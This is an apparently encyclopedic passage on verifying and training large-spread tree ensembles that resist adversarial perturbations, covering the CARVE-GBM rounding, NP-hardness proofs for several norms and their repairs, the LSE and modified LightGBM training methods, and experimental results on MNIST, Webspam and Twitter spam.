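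One remedy is to round the features to a few decimals before training, which is already common practice. The other is to use a smaller power of ten during verification and round any remaining decimals. The CARVE-GBM paper proposes rounding the costs down and the limit up. Every real attack then still fits within the limit, so the verifier cannot miss one. However, it may accept a combination that exceeds the true limit, and so flag a robust input as vulnerable.

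Suppose the L1 budget is 2.5 and an attack needs two leaves that cost 1.4 each. The attack is impossible because its total cost is 2.8. Rounding to whole numbers makes each cost 1 and the budget 3, so the attack wrongly appears to fit. Keeping one decimal place, by multiplying the original values by 10, makes each cost 14 and the budget 25, which removes the false alarm.

An attack flagged by such a false alarm always works at a slightly larger budget. Rounding lowers the perturbation counted for each attacked tree by less than one unit and raises the limit by less than one unit. Under L1, if the verifier uses a table in steps of 0.001 and flags an attack on 9 trees, the attack works for a budget at most 0.01 larger than the one the user chose. If the verifier proves robustness, the proof holds for the user's chosen budget without any adjustment.

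Some evidence suggests that rounding has little effect on how many inputs can be proved robust in practice. Wang and colleagues had used a similar rounded table for boosted stumps, which are trees with a single test, and compared it with exact integer programming under L1 on five datasets. Rounding raised the share of test inputs without a proof of robustness by at most 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 10.45% to 10.55% on images of shoes. However, each of their ensembles had only 20 stumps, and rounding errors can accumulate further when an attack involves more trees.

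### Bounding the score instead of the class

Γ is the largest possible change in the score, so the verifier can also prove limits on how much the score changes, whether or not the class does. Γ is the largest possible rise if the verifier treats the input as negative, and the largest possible fall if it treats the input as positive.

Calzavara and colleagues use this to check three properties from earlier work on security classifiers. Two concern features that an attacker can easily change, such as the number of tweets an account posts per day.

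- **Stability:** changing one cheap feature by any amount moves the score by no more than a fixed limit.
- **Maximum score decrease:** changing any or all of the cheap features by any amount lowers the score by no more than a fixed limit.
- **Small neighbourhood:** changing every feature by up to ε standard deviations moves the score by no more than a constant times ε.

The earlier work defined these properties for all possible inputs, but CARVE-GBM checks them for one input at a time. For the first two, the verifier assigns an infinite distance to any leaf that the attacker could reach only by changing other features.

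None of the three properties involves the shared budget that makes the knapsack problem difficult. For stability, the large-spread condition allows only one tree to test the feature, so only that tree's score can change. For maximum score decrease, the attacker may change all the low-cost features at once, and each appears in at most one tree, so the attacker can reach the worst leaf in every tree. The small-neighbourhood property is an L∞ check with each feature measured in standard deviations.

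### The proof that L1 is hard

The knapsack table can be enormous under L1, so it does not give a polynomial-time algorithm. Calzavara and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP. Their proof translates the subset-sum problem into a boosted ensemble. The problem is to decide, given positive integers s₁, …, sₘ and a target G, whether some of the integers add up to exactly G.

The translation turns each number sᵢ into a stump that tests feature i at the threshold sᵢ. The stump's score is 0 at or below the threshold and sᵢ above it. The cut-off and the attacker's L1 budget are both G. Every feature of the input to be checked has the value ζ = 1/(m + 1), and the input's true class is negative.

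No two stumps share a feature, so the ensemble is large-spread for any budget. The unaltered input is below every threshold. Its total score is 0, and the ensemble correctly predicts the negative class.

Suppose an attacker pushes r of the features past their thresholds. The total score becomes S, the sum of the corresponding numbers, so the attack changes the prediction only if S ≥ G. Each threshold sᵢ is a distance sᵢ − ζ from the input, so the total change to the input is slightly more than S − rζ. For this to fit within the budget of G, S must be less than G + rζ. Since r is at most m, rζ is at most m/(m + 1), which is less than 1. S is therefore a whole number that is at least G and less than G + 1, so it equals G. Any successful attack thus gives a solution to the subset-sum problem.

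Conversely, suppose some of the numbers add up to G. Crossing their thresholds gives a score of G, which is enough to change the prediction. The thresholds are G − rζ away in total, which leaves rζ of the budget to move the features slightly past them, so the attack succeeds. If the features started at 0 instead of ζ, the attack would need a total change slightly larger than G and would fail.

For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 6, ζ is 1/4 and the thresholds are 2.75, 4.75 and 5.75 away. If the target is 8, the attacker can cross the thresholds for 3 and 5 with a total perturbation of just over 7.5 and reach a score of 8. If the target is 10, crossing the thresholds for 5 and 6 takes a perturbation of more than 10.5, which is over the budget, and crossing those for 3 and 6 gives a score of only 9. The ensemble is therefore robust on this input, which is consistent with no selection from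 3, 5 and 6 adding up to 10.

Translating a subset sum problem into an ensemble is quick because the ensemble has only m stumps and its thresholds are the numbers from the problem. A fast exact verifier for L1 would therefore give a fast way to solve subset sum, which is NP-hard.

The ensembles in this proof consist of trees of depth 1 that share no features, so shallower trees or wider gaps between thresholds would not make the problem easy. The proof does need numbers with many digits. If the numbers are small, the same kind of table that CARVE-GBM uses solves subset sum quickly. For L1, the large-spread condition therefore removes the exponential growth with the number of trees but not the exponential growth with the number of digits.

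Restricting the leaf scores would also help. If they are all multiples of 0.01 within a fixed range, a verifier can give the table one column for each possible total gain and record the smallest perturbation that achieves it. The table stays small no matter how many digits the distances have.

### L0 is easier than the theorem states

The hardness theorem also covers L0 in both the 2024 preprint by Calzavara and colleagues and the published version, but their algorithm solves the L0 case in polynomial time.

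L0 costs are already whole numbers, so the table needs no scaling, and only a very large budget k could make it large. The running time has been called pseudo-polynomial because k could be large compared with the ensemble. But an attacker gains nothing by changing a feature that no tree tests, and an ensemble with N nodes tests fewer than N features, so the verifier can reduce any larger budget to N without affecting the answer.

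The factor 2^D is an upper bound on the number of leaves in a tree, and the whole ensemble has fewer than N leaves, so this factor is not an obstacle either. Filling in one column of the table requires visiting each leaf once, so filling in the whole table takes at most O(N²) steps. The scores may have many digits, but the algorithm only adds and compares them.

The error in the L0 proof is the size of the ensemble it builds. For each number sᵢ, the proof creates sᵢ new features and a chain of sᵢ tests, one per feature. The attacker must change all sᵢ features to reach the leaf with score sᵢ at the end of the chain. The construction encodes the subset-sum problem correctly, but a 20-digit number becomes a chain of at least 10¹⁹ nodes.

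The translation has to write out every node of the ensemble, including the leaves, because the ensemble is the verifier's input. The paper's argument that the translation is still quick because it can skip some leaves therefore fails. The chains are short enough to write out quickly only if the numbers are small, and subset sum is easy for small numbers. The theorem could hold for ensembles in a compressed format that describes a long chain in a few symbols, but ordinary tree ensembles list every node.

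Verification under L0 takes polynomial time for large-spread boosted ensembles, although it is NP-complete for arbitrary ensembles. The main drawback of L0 is that it restricts training, since no two trees may test the same feature.

### L2 and higher norms need a different proof

Calzavara and colleagues try to extend the L1 proof to L2 and higher norms by replacing each threshold and score sᵢ, the budget and the cut-off with their p-th powers, but this does not work. For example, if p = 2, the numbers are 1 and 1, and the target is 2, then both stumps have a threshold and a score of 1, and the cut-off is 2² = 4. Even if the attacker crosses both thresholds, the score is only 2, so the ensemble is robust although the numbers add up to the target.

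The construction can also fail in the other direction, with an attack succeeding even though no selection of the numbers adds up to the target. With the numbers 3 and 3 and the target 4, the thresholds and scores are 9, and the budget and cut-off are 16. Crossing both thresholds requires an L2 perturbation of about 12.7, which is within the budget, and gives a score of 18, which is above the cut-off.

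The theorem still holds for these norms, and using roots where the printed proof uses powers repairs the proof. Wang and colleagues had already used roots in 2020, when they translated the knapsack problem into boosted stumps for every p between 0 and ∞. An item of weight w becomes a stump whose threshold is w^(1/p) away from the input, and the L_p norm raises this distance to the power p, which gives w again. Each stump tests a different feature, so their ensembles are large-spread, although the term did not yet exist.

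The same idea works for subset sum. Every feature starts at 0, the thresholds are at sᵢ^(1/p), and the scores sᵢ and the cut-off G stay the same. The budget k satisfies k^p = G + ½. If the attacker crosses thresholds whose numbers sᵢ add up to S, the p-th power of the perturbation's p-norm is slightly more than S. The attack therefore succeeds exactly when G ≤ S < G + ½, which means S = G because S is a whole number.

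Both counterexamples now give the correct answer. For 1 and 1 with target 2, crossing both thresholds requires a perturbation of about 1.41, which is within the budget of about 1.58, and reaches the cut-off. For 3 and 3 with target 4, a single stump scores only 3, and crossing both thresholds requires a perturbation of about 2.45, which exceeds the budget of about 2.12.

Most roots have infinitely many decimals, so a computer has to round them during the translation. The margin of ½ allows this as long as the total error in the p-th powers of the thresholds and the error in k^p each stay below ¼. For a fixed p, the number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the length of the original subset-sum problem, so the translation remains quick and the hardness result holds.

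## Training ensembles that satisfy the large-spread condition

Ordinary random forests are far from large-spread. Calzavara and colleagues trained forests with scikit-learn, a standard Python library, on four datasets: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing images, Webspam and a malware collection called REWEMA. Every pair of trees in these forests violated the condition, probably because trees grown on similar samples of the same data end up with similar thresholds for the most informative features.

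Calzavara and colleagues' first method trains an ordinary forest and then prunes it. They chose this approach because it reuses existing software and needs less data than dividing up the training data so that different trees learn different thresholds. They also considered writing a new learning algorithm that avoids thresholds already in use.

### Choosing compatible trees is NP-hard

The simplest way to prune would be to train a large forest and keep only trees that together form a large-spread ensemble. However, Calzavara and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given forest contains s such trees, where the user chooses s in advance.

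The large-spread condition only concerns pairs of trees, so a graph can represent the problem. Each tree is a point, and a line joins two trees if their thresholds are far enough apart. A large-spread subset is a clique, meaning a set of points in which a line joins every pair. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of size s is NP-hard.

To complete the proof, Calzavara and colleagues show that any graph can arise from some forest. They create one feature for every pair of points that no line joins. Each point becomes a tree that tests the features for its missing lines, all at the threshold 1. Two trees therefore clash exactly when no line joins their points. For example, suppose lines join A to B and B to C, but not A to C. The only feature is the one for A and C, and both of their trees test it. B's tree is a single leaf with no tests, so it can stay with either of the others, but the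 three cannot all stay together.

The paper specifies one feature per level of each tree. A complete tree doubles in size with each level, which would make the translation too slow. A chain of tests, each with a leaf attached, avoids this because it needs only one test per feature.

Clashes between trees in real forests are a bigger obstacle than worst-case hardness, which might not matter much in practice because training happens once and an approximate search could be good enough. If every pair of trees clashes, the graph has no lines and the largest large-spread subset is a single tree, so even a perfect search can't find a larger one. Getting a larger subset then requires changing the trees themselves.

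### Pushing thresholds apart

The training algorithm, LSE, combines pruning with changes to the thresholds. The user supplies the training data, the number of trees m, the norm, the budget k and the usual settings, such as maximum depth. LSE then works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary random forest with several times too many trees. The multiple, called MULT, was 2, 4 or 6 in the experiments.
2. Move one randomly chosen tree into a new ensemble.
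3. For each remaining tree, count the features on which it has a threshold within 2k of one in the ensemble. Pick the tree with the lowest count.
4. For each clashing pair of thresholds, draw a random number δ from a fixed interval, lower the smaller threshold by δ and raise the larger one by δ. Go through the ensemble again until no clashes remain or the number of passes reaches a limit, MAX_ITER.
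5. If the clashes are gone, keep the enlarged ensemble. Otherwise discard the new tree and go back to the ensemble as it was.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the ensemble has m trees. If the candidates run out first, training fails and returns nothing.

In the earlier example, three trees test one feature at thresholds 10, 12 and 17, and a budget of 2 requires gaps of more than 4. If LSE starts with the tree that tests at 10, it adds the tree that tests at 17 next, because the two thresholds are 7 apart. The last tree tests at 12, which is too close to 10. If the interval for δ runs from k to 1.5k, LSE draws δ between 2 and 3, say 2.3, and moves 10 down to 7.7 and 12 up to 14.3.

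Now 14.3 is too close to 17, with a gap of only 2.7. If LSE next draws 2.1, it moves these two thresholds to 12.2 and 19.1. The thresholds are then 7.7, 12.2 and 19.1, and the smallest gap is 4.5, so the ensemble is large-spread.

Each draw from this interval widens a gap by 2k to 3k, which is almost always enough for that pair of thresholds. Calzavara and colleagues also tried an interval from 0.5k to k, which widens the gap by k to 2k, so two identical thresholds need at least two draws. They saw no clear pattern in which interval worked better, but the smaller shifts did better in their tuning results for 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, ensemble size and budget.

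Smaller shifts are attractive because LSE does not refit the trees to the data after moving their thresholds. In the example, a training input with the value 9 passes the original test "at most 10" but fails it once the threshold is 7.7. The input then goes down the other branch, where the later tests and leaf labels were fitted to different inputs. LSE does not relabel the leaves or check that the moved threshold still separates the classes. It also ignores accuracy when it picks the next tree, so it can choose a poor tree that uses unusual features over a good one.

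The harm from shifting a threshold depends on how many inputs lie between its old and new values. If two trees both split a binary feature at 0.5, their thresholds can move to 0.48 and 0.52 without changing which branch any input takes. That 0.04 gap is enough for a budget of 0.015. But when a feature's values are close together, a small shift can redirect many inputs.

The published algorithm also doesn't keep thresholds within the range of the data. Repeated shifts can push a threshold below a feature's lowest value or above its highest. The ensemble can still satisfy the large-spread condition, but the test that uses this threshold then gives the same answer for every input, so it no longer helps with classification.

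### How many trees can use one feature

For a feature with values from 0 to 1, the limit of 34 trees at a budget of 0.015 follows from a general formula. A threshold is useful only if it lies in this range, since otherwise it separates nothing. If n trees each test the feature at one useful threshold, there are n − 1 gaps between neighbouring thresholds. Each gap is larger than 2k, and together they are smaller than 1. Therefore

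(n − 1) · 2k < 1, or n < 1 + 1/(2k).

With k = 0.015, the right-hand side is about 34.3, so at most 34 trees can test the same feature. The limit is 50 trees for a budget of 0.010 and 100 for 0.005, the other two budgets that Calzavara and colleagues tried on images. At the largest budget, at least 67 trees in an ensemble of 101 cannot use a given feature, however informative it is, and must split on others. The limit is tighter if some trees test the feature at several widely spaced thresholds, because the thresholds in other trees must be far enough from all of them.

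Images with 784 pixels and 34 places for tests on each pixel have 26,656 places in total. An ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 needs at most 6,363 of them, since each tree has at most 63 tests. But many of the places are on pixels near the edge, which are blank in almost every image, so the number of useful places depends on how many informative features the data has.

The number of trees that can use a feature also depends on how the feature's values are distributed. For Webspam, the largest budget was 0.0006, and the formula would allow 834 trees per feature if the values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. If nearly all of them lay within 0.01 of zero, the useful range would have room for only 9 trees. Some of Webspam's important features do have very skewed distributions, and Calzavara and colleagues report that ordinary forests place their thresholds on these features close together.

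### Separate groups of features

Each new tree must keep its thresholds far enough from those already in the ensemble on the same features, so LSE becomes more likely to fail as the ensemble grows. Hierarchical training reduces this problem by dividing the features into several groups, running LSE separately on each group and merging the results. For example, four groups can each supply 25 trees to an ensemble of 100. Trees from different groups share no features, so their thresholds cannot conflict and the merged ensemble is also large-spread.

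With 101 trees in four groups, only about 25 trees can use any one pixel, which is below the limit of 34 for a budget of 0.015. However, no tree can use all the features, so none can learn a pattern that combines features from different groups.

Calzavara and colleagues tested one to six groups in a search over 72 combinations of settings, scoring each combination by the average of its accuracy and robustness on a held-out fifth of the training data. A single group was best in 18 of the 24 cases, including all 12 with 25 trees. With 101 trees, several groups were best on Webspam at every budget, but on the other three datasets only at the largest budget, where the best number was four for MNIST, five for Fashion-MNIST and two for REWEMA. Dividing the features therefore seems worthwhile mainly when there is little room to keep thresholds apart.

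The idea comes from an earlier method, the Feature Partitioned Forest, which Calzavara and colleagues designed for an L0 attacker who can change b features. The method randomly divides the features into 2b + 1 groups of nearly equal size and trains one tree on each group, so the attacker can never affect a majority of the trees.

To build a larger forest, the method repeats this with new random groups. It rejects a round if the trees together do no better on the training data than always predicting the most common class. After r rounds, the forest has r(2b + 1) trees, and an attacker can affect at most rb of them. The trees within each round satisfy the large-spread condition, but the full forest generally does not, because trees from different rounds may share features.

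The method guarantees that most votes stay the same, but not that those votes are correct. For example, if b is 3, a round has seven trees, and one tree that is already wrong plus three that the attacker controls are enough to make the prediction wrong.

Small groups can also make the individual trees weak. One of the test datasets describes wines by 13 features. Preparing for an attacker who changes five features requires 11 groups, so each tree can use only one or two features. The 11-group forest classified 32 of 36 unaltered test wines correctly, compared with 35 for a forest with five groups. When an attacker could change any three features, the 11-group forest still classified 22 correctly, while an ordinary random forest got none right. The test set is very small, but these results show why the method needs data with many informative features.

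### Blocking thresholds during boosting

For boosted ensembles, Calzavara and colleagues enforce the large-spread condition during training. Their modified version of LightGBM records the thresholds it has used for each feature. When it builds a later tree, it skips every threshold that is too close to one in an earlier tree, so the finished ensemble is large-spread without any repairs.

Suppose the budget is 0.015 and the first tree splits a feature at 0.50. Later trees cannot use any threshold from 0.47 to 0.53 for that feature. If the second tree splits it at 0.54, the blocked range for all later trees grows to 0.47 to 0.57. Blocked thresholds never become available again, so the set of available thresholds can only shrink as trees are added.

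A feature can run out of available thresholds well before 34 trees have used it, because LightGBM picks thresholds for their immediate benefit, not to leave room for later ones. Two thresholds 0.06 apart block everything between them, so 17 trees with thresholds spaced this way could block the whole range from 0 to 1. A single tree could do the same if it tested the feature 17 times.

Binary features run out of usable thresholds even sooner. LightGBM chooses from a list of candidate thresholds that it computes from the data, and for a binary feature the list normally has one useful entry. Once one tree has used that threshold, no later tree can. LSE is more flexible because it can move thresholds on a binary feature apart without changing which side of them 0 and 1 fall on.

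Under L0, no two trees in a large-spread ensemble may share a feature, so an ensemble for Webspam, which has 254 features, can have at most 254 trees that test a feature. The experiments allowed up to 500 trees.

Training ends early if LightGBM finds no useful split among the remaining thresholds. The ensemble is then smaller but still works and is still large-spread, whereas LSE returns nothing when it cannot find enough trees.

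Boosting can partly make up for the blocked thresholds. If the best threshold is blocked, the new tree uses the best one still available, and later trees can correct the resulting errors. The earliest trees, which usually reduce the error most, also have the widest choice of thresholds. In a random forest, the trees grow independently, so no tree is trained to correct the errors that LSE introduces by moving another tree's thresholds.

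Calzavara and colleagues think this is probably why large-spread boosted ensembles lose little or no accuracy. Another possible reason is that LightGBM calculates leaf scores after choosing the permitted thresholds, so the scores fit the final tree. The experiments compare the two training methods only as a whole, so they do not show how much each effect contributes.

Further tuning may be necessary. On a dataset of spam links from Twitter, the best large-spread model was poor at recognising spam, so Calzavara and colleagues also tuned the weight of spam examples in training, trying values from one to two times the normal weight.

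### Training time

In the worst case, LSE adds O(MAX_ITER · m³n²) to the time needed to train the original forest, where m is the number of trees and n is the largest number of nodes in a tree. One pass through the ensemble compares every threshold with every threshold in the other trees, which takes up to m²n² steps. LSE makes up to MAX_ITER passes for each tree it tries to add, and the number of trees it tries is proportional to m. Calzavara and colleagues note that better data structures would make LSE faster, but they left this for later work because training usually happens only once.

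They measured the training time with trees of depth 6, six groups of features and a limit of 500 passes. Ensembles of 75 trees took at most 145 seconds on any dataset at any budget. With 101 trees and the largest budget for each dataset, training took 13 seconds on REWEMA, 113 on Fashion-MNIST, 137 on MNIST and 1,835 (about half an hour) on Webspam. With the smallest budgets, 101 trees took at most 35 seconds.

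The time for the slowest case grew much faster than the factor m³n² alone. Going from 75 to 101 trees should multiply the time by about 2.4, but on Webspam at the largest budget it rose almost 13-fold, from 145 to 1,835 seconds. Adding a level to the trees roughly doubles the number of nodes, so it should multiply the time by about 4. But 101 trees of depth 5 took at most 122 seconds, so going to depth 6 multiplied the time by at least 15. This is probably because LSE also needs more passes to remove the clashes as space runs out. The formula accounts for these passes only through the limit MAX_ITER, which is the same for easy and difficult cases.

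These times are for one training run, and searching all 72 combinations of settings takes up to 72 runs. A user who wants protection against a larger budget may have to start again. The modified LightGBM avoids the repeated passes because it only has to check whether each candidate threshold is blocked.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* overlooks both LSE and the modified LightGBM when it states that no one has designed a training method for low verification time. No training algorithm for large-spread ensembles appears to have been published since the boosted method. One of the original proposals, to divide the training examples instead of the features so that each tree learns from well-separated data, also seems to remain untested. Calzavara and colleagues also suggest combining the large-spread condition with existing algorithms that train trees to resist attacks,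 since the condition makes robustness easier to check but is not directly meant to increase it.

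## Measured accuracy, robustness and verification time of large-spread ensembles

Keeping thresholds apart causes no measurable loss of accuracy on some datasets and a large loss on others. The evidence comes from experiments by Calzavara and colleagues on majority-vote forests (2023) and boosted ensembles (2025).

### Majority-vote forests

In 2023 Calzavara and colleagues compared LSE-trained forests with ordinary random forests of the same size on four binary classification tasks: T-shirts against dresses from Fashion-MNIST, 2s against 6s from MNIST, malware detection on REWEMA and spam detection on Webspam. The small forests had 25 trees of depth 4, and the large ones had 101 trees of depth 6.

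Forests of each size were trained for three L∞ budgets: 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015 on the first three datasets, and 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0006 on Webspam, where earlier tests had shown that models cannot withstand larger changes. CARVE checked the large-spread forests, and SILVA checked the ordinary ones with a limit of one second per input.

With 101 trees and the largest budget for each dataset, the results were:

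| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Errors, ordinary | Errors, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.96 | 0.92 | 4% | 8% | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% | 1% | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.94 |
| REWEMA | 0.98 | 0.88 | 2% | 12% | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Webspam | 0.94 | 0.85 | 6% | 15% | 0.81 | 0.82 |

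The losses look worse when expressed as error rates. The large-spread forest makes twice as many mistakes on Fashion-MNIST, two and a half times as many on Webspam and about six times as many on REWEMA. The published figures have only two decimals, so the true multiple for REWEMA could be anywhere from five to eight. Calzavara and colleagues call the loss acceptable, partly because every forest still does much better than always guessing the larger class, but that is a weak standard for a malware detector.

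Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how many inputs come from attackers. If attackers send a fraction a of the inputs and always find an attack when one exists, the share of correct predictions is (1 − a) × accuracy + a × robustness. By this measure, the large-spread forest is better when attackers send more than about 10% of the inputs on Fashion-MNIST, 50% on REWEMA and about 90% on Webspam. On MNIST, it is better if attackers send any inputs.

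The heavy losses occur only in the large forests. With 25 trees, the large-spread condition lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 on any dataset. On Webspam at the largest budget, the small large-spread forest was both more accurate (0.89 against 0.85) and more robust (0.85 against 0.82) than the large one. A small forest is therefore a sensible one to try first when large spread is needed.

The REWEMA results are harder to explain. The ordinary forest's accuracy rose from 0.88 at the small size to 0.98 at the large size, but the large-spread forests stayed at 0.88 or 0.89, even at the smallest budget. Crowding on features with evenly spread values can't be the reason, because a budget of 0.005 leaves room for 100 trees on such a feature.

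Calzavara and colleagues looked for an explanation in permutation importance, which measures how much shuffling one feature's values among the inputs lowers a model's accuracy. On REWEMA, the ordinary forests relied heavily on a few numerical features, while the large-spread forests relied less on these and more on categorical and ordinal features. On Webspam, both kinds of forest favoured numerical features with many distinct values, but the ordinary forests also used some features whose values cluster near zero. The large-spread forests preferred features with more scattered values.

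This would account for both the gain in robustness and the loss of accuracy, since an attacker has to make a larger change to cross a threshold between scattered values. Results under other norms fit this explanation. An L1 attacker is weaker than an L∞ attacker with the same budget, and the difference can be large on MNIST, where the robustness of the 25-tree forest for a budget of 0.015 was 0.83 under L∞, 0.88 under L2 and 0.93 under L1. On REWEMA and Webspam, the choice of norm never changed robustness by more than 0.02, apparently because most attackers there cannot cross the important thresholds, however they distribute the change across features.

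However, the importance scores are for the finished forests, so they do not show whether LSE caused the damage by selecting trees or by shifting thresholds. Nobody has tested the two steps separately.

The large-spread forest was more robust in 23 of the 24 comparisons and equally robust in the other. No theorem predicts this, but a likely reason is that a small change to one feature can flip the predictions of many trees in an ordinary forest but only one in a large-spread forest.

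The comparison also somewhat favours the large-spread forests. Calzavara and colleagues searched for LSE settings that gave both robustness and accuracy, but they describe no such search for the ordinary forests. This probably inflates the gain, though it's unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 0.51 and 0.89.

### Boosted ensembles

The 2025 experiments removed this imbalance. Calzavara and colleagues tuned both the ordinary and the large-spread boosted ensembles for accuracy alone, allowing up to 500 trees with up to 256 leaves each. They used the same tasks as before except REWEMA. They verified the ordinary ensembles with SILVA under L∞ and with integer programming under L0 and L1, with a limit of ten seconds per input.

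These are the results for the largest budget under each norm:

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞ | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L0 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.97 |
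| MNIST | L0 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.44 ± 0.21 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | L1 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 ± 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Webspam | L∞ | 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.79 ± 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Webspam | L0 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.79 |
| Webspam | L1 | 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | unknown | 0.89 |

Under L∞, accuracy to two decimals was no lower with the large-spread condition on any dataset at any budget. Under the other norms, the largest drop in accuracy was 0.03 on Webspam, which raises the error rate from about 1% to about 4%.

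The losses under L0 are unsurprising, because no two trees may share a feature. L1 requires the same gaps between thresholds as L∞ at the same budget, but the L1 budgets in these tests were five to ten times as large. A budget of 0.15 requires gaps of more than 0.3, so at most four trees can use any one pixel. Remarkably, accuracy on the two image datasets fell by no more than 0.01.

Robustness is harder to compare, because many of the ordinary ensembles' figures are wide intervals. On Webspam under L∞, for example, the ordinary ensemble's robustness at the largest budget lies between 0.61 and 0.97. The large-spread ensemble scored 0.96, which could be a large improvement or a slight decline. Across the nine L∞ comparisons, the large-spread ensemble is certainly more robust in four, including all three on MNIST. In the other five, the ordinary ensemble's interval reaches at least as high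 as the large-spread figure. For L0 and L1 on Webspam, there is no usable interval. Under L0, integer programming ran out of time on more than 90% of the inputs.

On Fashion-MNIST under L1, where the verifiers reached a result for every input, robustness fell from 0.72 to 0.66 at the largest budget. Under L0, with a budget of three changed features, it fell from 0.86 to 0.85. Calzavara and colleagues say that such declines occur when the best large-spread ensemble is noticeably smaller than the best ordinary one. They suggest choosing the settings by robustness as well as accuracy, which is practical for large-spread ensembles because each check is quick. They did not do this themselves, since they could not have done the same for the ordinary ensembles.

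They also compared their two methods directly, training boosted large-spread ensembles with 101 trees of up to 64 leaves, the most that a tree of depth 6 can have. The boosted ensembles were at least as accurate in every case. At the largest budget, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.97 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.85 to 0.97 on Webspam. Robustness under L∞ rose from 0.82 to 0.96 on Webspam but fell from 0.89 to 0.88 on Fashion-MNIST, the only decline.

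Only part of the improvement on Webspam comes from a better way of enforcing the condition. Boosting also does better than a forest on this dataset without the condition, with the ordinary boosted ensemble reaching 0.99 and the ordinary forest 0.94. But the result shows that large-spread ensembles can be accurate on Webspam, so the earlier loss was largely due to the training method.

It is unknown whether the same is true of REWEMA, because the 2025 experiments left out the dataset with the worst loss. That dataset could well be difficult for boosting too, because the large-spread forests relied on its categorical and ordinal features, and the modified LightGBM soon runs out of thresholds on features with few distinct values.

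### Twitter spam

Calzavara and colleagues also trained boosted large-spread ensembles to detect spam accounts and spam links on Twitter. The tasks and the three security properties (stability, maximum score decrease and small neighbourhood) come from *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021). The account data have 15 features, of which 8 are cheap for a spammer to change, and the link data have 25, of which 4 are cheap to change.

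Each property has its own version of the large-spread condition, so Calzavara and colleagues trained a separate ensemble for each. They evaluated the ensembles by accuracy and by F1 score, which combines the share of spam that a filter catches with the share of flagged messages that are spam. Brackets show the change from the best ordinary boosted ensemble.

| Task | Property | Largest permitted change in score | Accuracy | F1 score | Verification time |
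|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Stability | 8 | 0.95 (0) | 0.95 (−0.01) | 3 s |
| Accounts | Maximum score decrease | 3.9 | 0.94 (−0.01) | 0.94 (−0.02) | 1 s |
| Accounts | Small neighbourhood | 5 | 0.93 (−0.02) | 0.93 (−0.03) | 1 s |
| Links | Stability | 8 | 0.97 (−0.02) | 0.97 (−0.02) | 12 s |
| Links | Maximum score decrease | 3.9 | 0.99 (0) | 0.98 (−0.01) | 8 s |
| Links | Small neighbourhood | 15 | 0.99 (0) | 0.98 (−0.01) | 4 s |

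Every ensemble satisfied its property on every test input (4,000 accounts and 63,401 links), but some of the limits are very loose. LightGBM converts scores to probabilities with the logistic curve, so a score of −4 means a 2% chance of spam and a score of 4 means 98%. A limit of 8 therefore allows a spammer to lower an account's spam probability from 98% to 2% by changing the number of tweets it posts per day, the feature tested. The small-neighbourhood limit for links is looser still, allowing a change from 99.9% to 0.1% when every feature moves by up to 1.5 standard deviations.

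The limit on score decreases is more informative. A score of 3.9 corresponds to a 98% chance of spam, and under this limit, an account or link that the ensemble rates at least that suspicious keeps a predicted chance of spam of at least 50%. However, the experiment let the attacker change only one cheap feature, whereas the definition allows changes to all of them at once.

No existing tool could check these properties on ordinary boosted ensembles, so there is no baseline. The ordinary ensembles may satisfy the looser limits too.

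Chen and colleagues required their properties to hold for every possible input, because attackers can send inputs unlike any in the test set. They trained one account classifier to satisfy five such properties at once, and its rate of catching spam was 5.4% lower than that of an ordinary boosted model. The large-spread ensembles' performance dropped less, but each had to satisfy only one property, on a fixed list of inputs.

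### Verification time

Calzavara and colleagues ran the 2023 timing on the MNIST forests with 101 trees and a budget of 0.015, allowing 60 seconds and 64 GB of memory per image. CARVE checked the whole test set of roughly 4,200 images in 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB. SILVA took 14,448 seconds, or about four hours, used up to 64 GB and left 190 images unresolved.

CARVE was therefore 112 times as fast, but this ratio depends on the time limit. If all 190 unresolved images ran for the full 60 seconds, they account for 11,400 of SILVA's 14,448 seconds. With a 120-second limit, SILVA's total rose to 22,220 seconds and the ratio to 172, although it resolved only 22 more images. On the images it resolved, SILVA took roughly 0.8 seconds each, about 25 times as long as CARVE.

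The unresolved images are the more serious problem, because some remained even when SILVA had more time or memory. Given ten minutes per image, it left 342 unresolved with 4 GB of memory, 216 with 32 GB and 168 with 100 GB.

SILVA verified the ordinary forest, while CARVE verified the large-spread one. Calzavara and colleagues chose this setup to compare current practice with their proposal as a whole. CARVE cannot handle the ordinary forest, but SILVA could have checked the large-spread one, and they report no such test. It is therefore unclear how much of the speed comes from CARVE and how much comes from using a forest that is easier for any verifier to check.

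The 2025 timings come closer to a like-for-like comparison. For each large-spread boosted ensemble, Calzavara and colleagues trained an ordinary one with the same number of trees and nodes, and timed the verifiers on 500 test inputs. The general verifier was again SILVA for L∞ and integer programming for the other norms. A selection of the results:

| Dataset | Norm | Budget | General verifier | CARVE-GBM |
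|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞ | 0.005 | 172 s | 12 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L∞ | 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1 | 0.15 | 39 s | 4 s |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |
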